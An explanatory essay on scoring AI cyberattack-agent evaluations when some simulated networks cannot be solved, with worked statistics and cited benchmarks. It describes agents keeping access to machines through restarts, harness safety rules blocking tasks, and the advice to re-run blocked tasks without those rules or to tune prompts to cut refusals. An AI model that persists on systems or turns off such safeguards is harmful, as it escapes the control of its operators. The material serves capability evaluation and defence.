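Their results can't show how common each cause is, because they analysed only the run that made the most progress for each combination of model, scenario and level of guidance. For the four models they compared most closely, problems with the environment were never among the judges' most common diagnoses. This would be expected even if such problems were frequent, because a run that stops when a server crashes is unlikely to be the one that made the most progress. To measure how often the environment causes failures, an evaluator would have to classify every run, including those that ended after a few turns.

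## How to report success when some runs could not succeed

An evaluator who knows which networks are impossible still has to decide whether to count the runs on them as failures or leave them out. This choice can change the success rate substantially, and evaluators have no settled standard for making it. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which the US standards agency NIST took comments until March 2026, describes consistent practices for AI evaluations as "only beginning to emerge".

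### The procedure

The results are easiest to interpret if the evaluator works in this order:

1. Check whether each network is solvable before any agent attacks it.
2. Write down the rules for leaving out networks or runs, also before testing.
3. Log the cause of every failed attempt.
4. Run the agent several times on each network.
5. Publish the number of runs and successes for each network, including those left out.

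Evaluators should check whether each network is solvable before testing the agent, because the check can be wrong. A script that replays a known solution may fail on a network that an agent could complete. Suppose this happens at random on 10% of networks, and an agent completes 60 of 100 solvable networks. If the evaluator checks all 100 beforehand, the check excludes about 10, including about 6 that the agent would complete, and the success rate stays at 54/90, or 60%. If the evaluator checks only the 40 networks where the agent failed, the check excludes about 4 failures and no successes, so the rate rises to 60/96, or 62.5%. Restoring an excluded network because the agent completed it has the same effect.

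The evaluator should count networks that they can neither solve nor prove impossible as a separate group. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for outliers in trial runs, because a task that looks easy but that no agent solves may be impossible.

*Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) studies whether agents recognise tasks they can't complete. It separates feasibility, which depends only on the task and its environment, from success, which also depends on the agent. A fair rule excludes networks based only on feasibility, so the evaluator can list them before running any agent. Runs cut off by an outage need a separate rule.

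In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues propose that evaluators register their plan in advance and document and justify any departure from it. They borrow the idea from medicine, where drug developers had an incentive to hide evidence that a drug didn't work, and where most countries now require them to register their methods and analysis before a trial.

For each failed attempt, the log should record the target, the exploit, the attempt number, whether the preconditions held, the result of the random draw and the message the agent received. Tests on real machines can at least log where a run failed. *CyberPersistBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has 203 tasks in which an agent starts with limited access to a machine and must keep that access through restarts and other disruptions. It scores six levels in sequence. One model, GLM-5.2, passed the first level in 58.6% of tasks but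 the second in only 43.3%, which shows where many of its runs failed. When the researchers switched on security controls, they also recorded which rule had blocked an action.

Chen and colleagues gave each agent three tries at a task and counted the task as solved if any of them worked. An evaluator who scores this way needs to calculate the ceiling the same way. On network A with four attempts per run, a perfect agent succeeds in 80.6% of single runs, but its chance of succeeding at least once in three runs is 99.3%. For an agent that succeeds in 78% of single runs, that chance is 98.9%. Counting any success in three runs shrinks the gap between the two agents from 2.6 percentage points to about 0.3, so the report should also give the results of the individual runs.

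Kampakis and colleagues published counts for each network, which let a reader trace all of Agent 2's failures to one network. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues found no acknowledgement of weaknesses in design or implementation in eight of the ten benchmarks they assessed.

### A sample report

Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 100 networks like A and 100 like B, with one run on each and up to four attempts per run. The agent reaches the goal in 78 runs, all on networks like A. The *conditional success rate* counts only runs on networks the evaluator has shown to be solvable.

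| Figure | Calculation | Value | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw success rate | 78 / 200 | 39% | How often does the agent succeed on this mixture of networks? |
| Share of solvable networks | 100 / 200 | 50% | How much of the test could any agent have completed? |
| Conditional success rate | 78 / 100 | 78% | How often does the agent succeed where success is possible? |
| Achievable ceiling on solvable networks | From the exploit probabilities | 80.6% | How often would a perfect agent succeed there? |

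NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results may "conflate different notions of system performance". A reader who saw only the 39% might conclude that the agent plans badly, even though its success rate on the networks it could complete is close to the best possible.

The conditional rate has a 95% Wilson interval of 69% to 85%, which includes the ceiling, so the results are compatible with perfect play. The interval for the raw rate depends on how the evaluator chose the networks. If the evaluator drew 200 at random and half happened to be impossible, the interval is about 32% to 46%. If the evaluator fixed the half-and-half split in advance, only the runs on solvable networks add uncertainty, and the interval narrows to about 34% to 43%.

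Of the 122 failures, 100 were on impossible networks and 22 on solvable ones. A perfect agent would fail on an average of about 19 of the 100 solvable networks through bad luck, and would fail on 22 or more in about 29% of such tests. All 22 failures could therefore be bad luck, and the 3 above the average need not be errors by the agent.

A run can also contain both a mistake and bad luck. The agent might waste one of its four attempts on the wrong machine and then have two of the other three fail by chance. A perfect agent with the same luck would also have failed, because it would have had at most two successes and network A requires three.

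With the attempt logs, the evaluator can examine each run separately. If the simulator supports shared random draws, the evaluator can replay the best sequence of actions with the draws from that run and see whether it would have worked. The logs might show this:

| What happened in the failed run | Runs | Perfect agent with the same draws |
|---|---|---|
| The agent chose well, but too many attempts failed by chance | 17 | Fails |
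| The agent wasted an attempt, and too many others failed by chance | 2 | Fails |
| The agent wasted an attempt that it needed | 3 | Succeeds |

In this case, better decisions would have made three of the failed runs succeed. Another set of logs with 22 failures might include eight avoidable ones, or none. The comparison is less clear on networks with several routes, where a poor choice can succeed by luck after the best choice has failed.

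### Objections to leaving networks out

Real networks do block attackers, so the raw rate is the better guide to how an agent would perform outside the test if the evaluator chose the test networks at random from the kind that the agent will face. The evaluator then doesn't need to know which ones are solvable. But in the sample report, the evaluator decided that half would be impossible. If only 10% of real networks were solvable, and those were like A, the agent would succeed on 7.8% of all real networks. If 90% were solvable, it would succeed on 70.2%. The raw rate of 39% would be badly wrong in both cases, while anyone with the conditional rate can calculate the figure for whatever share of solvable networks seems realistic.

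Another objection is that evaluators can choose exclusions that flatter an agent. Even exclusions with an innocent reason can change a ranking, as happened in Chen and colleagues' study. They tested their models with a common harness, Inspect ReAct, and ran some of them again with commercial agent software. The safety rules of that software sometimes blocked all three attempts at a task, and the researchers dropped those tasks from the score. The last column below puts them back as failures:

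| Model | Agent software | Published result | Successes out of all 203 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspect ReAct | 86/203 (42.4%) | 42.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 81/181 (44.8%) | 39.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Inspect ReAct | 82/203 (40.4%) | 40.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 86/197 (43.7%) | 42.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol solved five fewer tasks with Codex CLI but has a higher published rate, because that rate is calculated over 22 fewer tasks. Over all 203 tasks, the order reverses. For Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from 3.3 percentage points to 2.0. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

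The exclusions depended on the combination of model and agent software. The dropped tasks were solvable, since the researchers had confirmed a reference solution for all 203 tasks. The software alone was not the cause, because GLM-5.2 also ran in Claude Code and its result covers all 203. Results that leave out the dropped tasks are therefore a poor basis for comparing such combinations.

Counting the blocked tasks as failures measures how much the model achieves with the software as supplied. Finding out which software helps the model more when nothing is blocked requires both results on the same 181 tasks. The totals are not enough, because they don't show how many of Inspect ReAct's 86 successes were among the 22 dropped tasks. Its rate on the other 181 could be anywhere from 35.4% to 47.5%, compared with 44.8% for Codex CLI.

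Chen and colleagues state the exclusion and print the counts, so a reader can recalculate the rates. Because exclusions can make an agent look better, there is reason to publish the number of networks with and without the impossible ones, and to use the same list of networks for every agent. That risk doesn't justify keeping impossible networks in every score, because an evaluator can also make an agent look worse by adding more of them.

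### Impossible networks as controls

Removing every impossible network would also remove a test of whether the agent can tell when to stop. Janisch and colleagues included a type of network with no sensitive host, where the best behaviour is to detect this and end the run, but their trained agents couldn't do so. The researchers limited every run to 20 steps and left the question of when to stop for future work.

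*DYNAS* (2026), which extends their simulator, generates networks with random firewall restrictions and measures reward, run length and captured hosts. These measures alone can't show whether an agent stopped at the right time, because a short run with few captured hosts could mean that the agent rightly stopped on an impossible network or that it gave up too early on a solvable one.

Evaluators can deal with impossible networks by keeping some on purpose and scoring them separately. Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) did this for agents that use software tools in *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* They had three language models solve ordinary tasks, identified the tools that every successful solution used, and removed those tools. This produced 1,036 tasks meant to be impossible. Human checkers reviewed a sample of 283 and confirmed that more than 94% were impossible.

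Cheng and colleagues reported one rate for success on the original tasks and another for how often a model wrongly continued with an impossible one:

| Model | Success on original tasks | Wrongly continued on impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 59.6% | 54.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.9% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.1% | 23.5% |

The model with the most successes was not the best at stopping. If an evaluator averaged the success rate on the original tasks with the rate of correct stops, GPT-5.5 would score about 64% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 53%, even though DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved more of the original tasks.

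A low rate of wrongly continuing isn't enough either, since an agent that always gives up would score a perfect 0%. The evaluator should also count how often the agent stops on solvable networks. An agent should get no credit for doing nothing, as it can on τ-bench's airline tasks.

This test is harder for attack agents. Cheng and colleagues asked models to judge a task before starting it, when they could see which tools were available, but an attack agent usually discovers a firewall only when the firewall blocks it. *Agentic Self-Awareness* uses a standard better suited to attack agents, under which the agent should abandon the task once the obstacle is evident and identify it.

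The step limit has to be high enough for an agent to benefit from giving up. With four attempts per run, as in the sample report, it gains almost nothing. With 20, it might take the web server on its first attempt and then fail five times in a row at the database server. If half the networks are like B, the probability of a firewall is then 99.8%, and an agent that keeps repeating the exploit will almost certainly waste its remaining 14 attempts.

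Impossible networks can also expose faults in the test. A success on one of them means the solvability check, the network file or the scoring is wrong. Cheng and colleagues found that several models gave correct answers even though the necessary tools were missing, and took this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the datasets. In the sample report, the agent had no successes in 100 runs on networks like B, so the rate of false successes there is probably below 3%.

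### Choosing a figure for the decision

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends that evaluators choose how to score and report an evaluation based on its purpose. The guide was published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the European Union. Agent evaluations are outside the guide's formal scope, but it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

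Agents are best compared by their conditional success rates on a shared list of solvable networks, together with the difference between them on each network. If they attack different mixtures of solvable and unsolvable networks, raw rates can easily lead to choosing the worse agent. Suppose a second agent attacks 150 solvable networks like A and 50 unsolvable ones like B, and succeeds 105 times. Its raw rate is 52.5%, well above the first agent's 39%, but its conditional rate is 70%, below the first agent's 78%.

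**Estimating the most a model can do.** A developer or government deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards should worry more about underestimating the model than overestimating it, because an underestimate may give attackers a dangerous capability, while an overestimate may cause unnecessary delay or restrictions. If stronger safeguards were required at a success rate of 50%, the agent in the sample report would be below the threshold on its raw rate and far above it on its conditional rate.

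Even the conditional rate can be too low for this purpose. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that evaluators may underestimate a model unless they draw out its best performance, for example by adjusting the prompt over several runs to reduce refusals. Evaluators should also set generous step limits and report every simulated network on which the model succeeded at least once.

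If safety rules blocked a task here, the evaluator should run it again without them instead of dropping it or counting it as a failure, because an attacker might use other software. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86 tasks with one harness and 81 with the other, so it solved between 86 and 167 tasks (42% to 82% of the benchmark) with at least one harness. Results for each task would give the exact number.

The raw rate is the right figure for judging a network's defences, because defences are meant to block attacks. Suppose a company has 200 networks like A and puts a firewall on half of them, which turns those into networks like B. The agent's raw success rate falls from 78% to 39%. Its conditional rate stays at 78% because it excludes every network that a firewall protected, so the firewalls appear to have had no effect.

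The comparison should use the same agent on the same networks with the defence on and off. Chen and colleagues did this on 128 tasks with security controls that are built into the software. The last column is calculated from their counts:

| Model | Solved with controls off | Solved with controls on | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52 | 17 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V4-pro | 52 | 14 | 73% |
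| GLM-5.2 | 44 | 13 | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43 | 11 | 74% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 24 | 7 | 71% |

The controls removed roughly 70% of each model's successes. DeepSeek-V4-pro's success rate fell by 29.7 percentage points and Kimi K2.6's by 13.3, because Kimi had fewer successes to lose. Comparing the drops in percentage points therefore makes the controls look more than twice as effective against DeepSeek-V4-pro.

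Defenders make a serious mistake if they trust a defence because a weak agent failed against it. With the controls on, Kimi succeeded in 5.5% of attacks and GPT-5.6 Sol in 13.3%, so someone who tested only Kimi would underestimate the risk. Chen and colleagues observed that agents mostly repeated blocked commands with small changes instead of trying another approach, so an attacker who adapts could succeed even more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.
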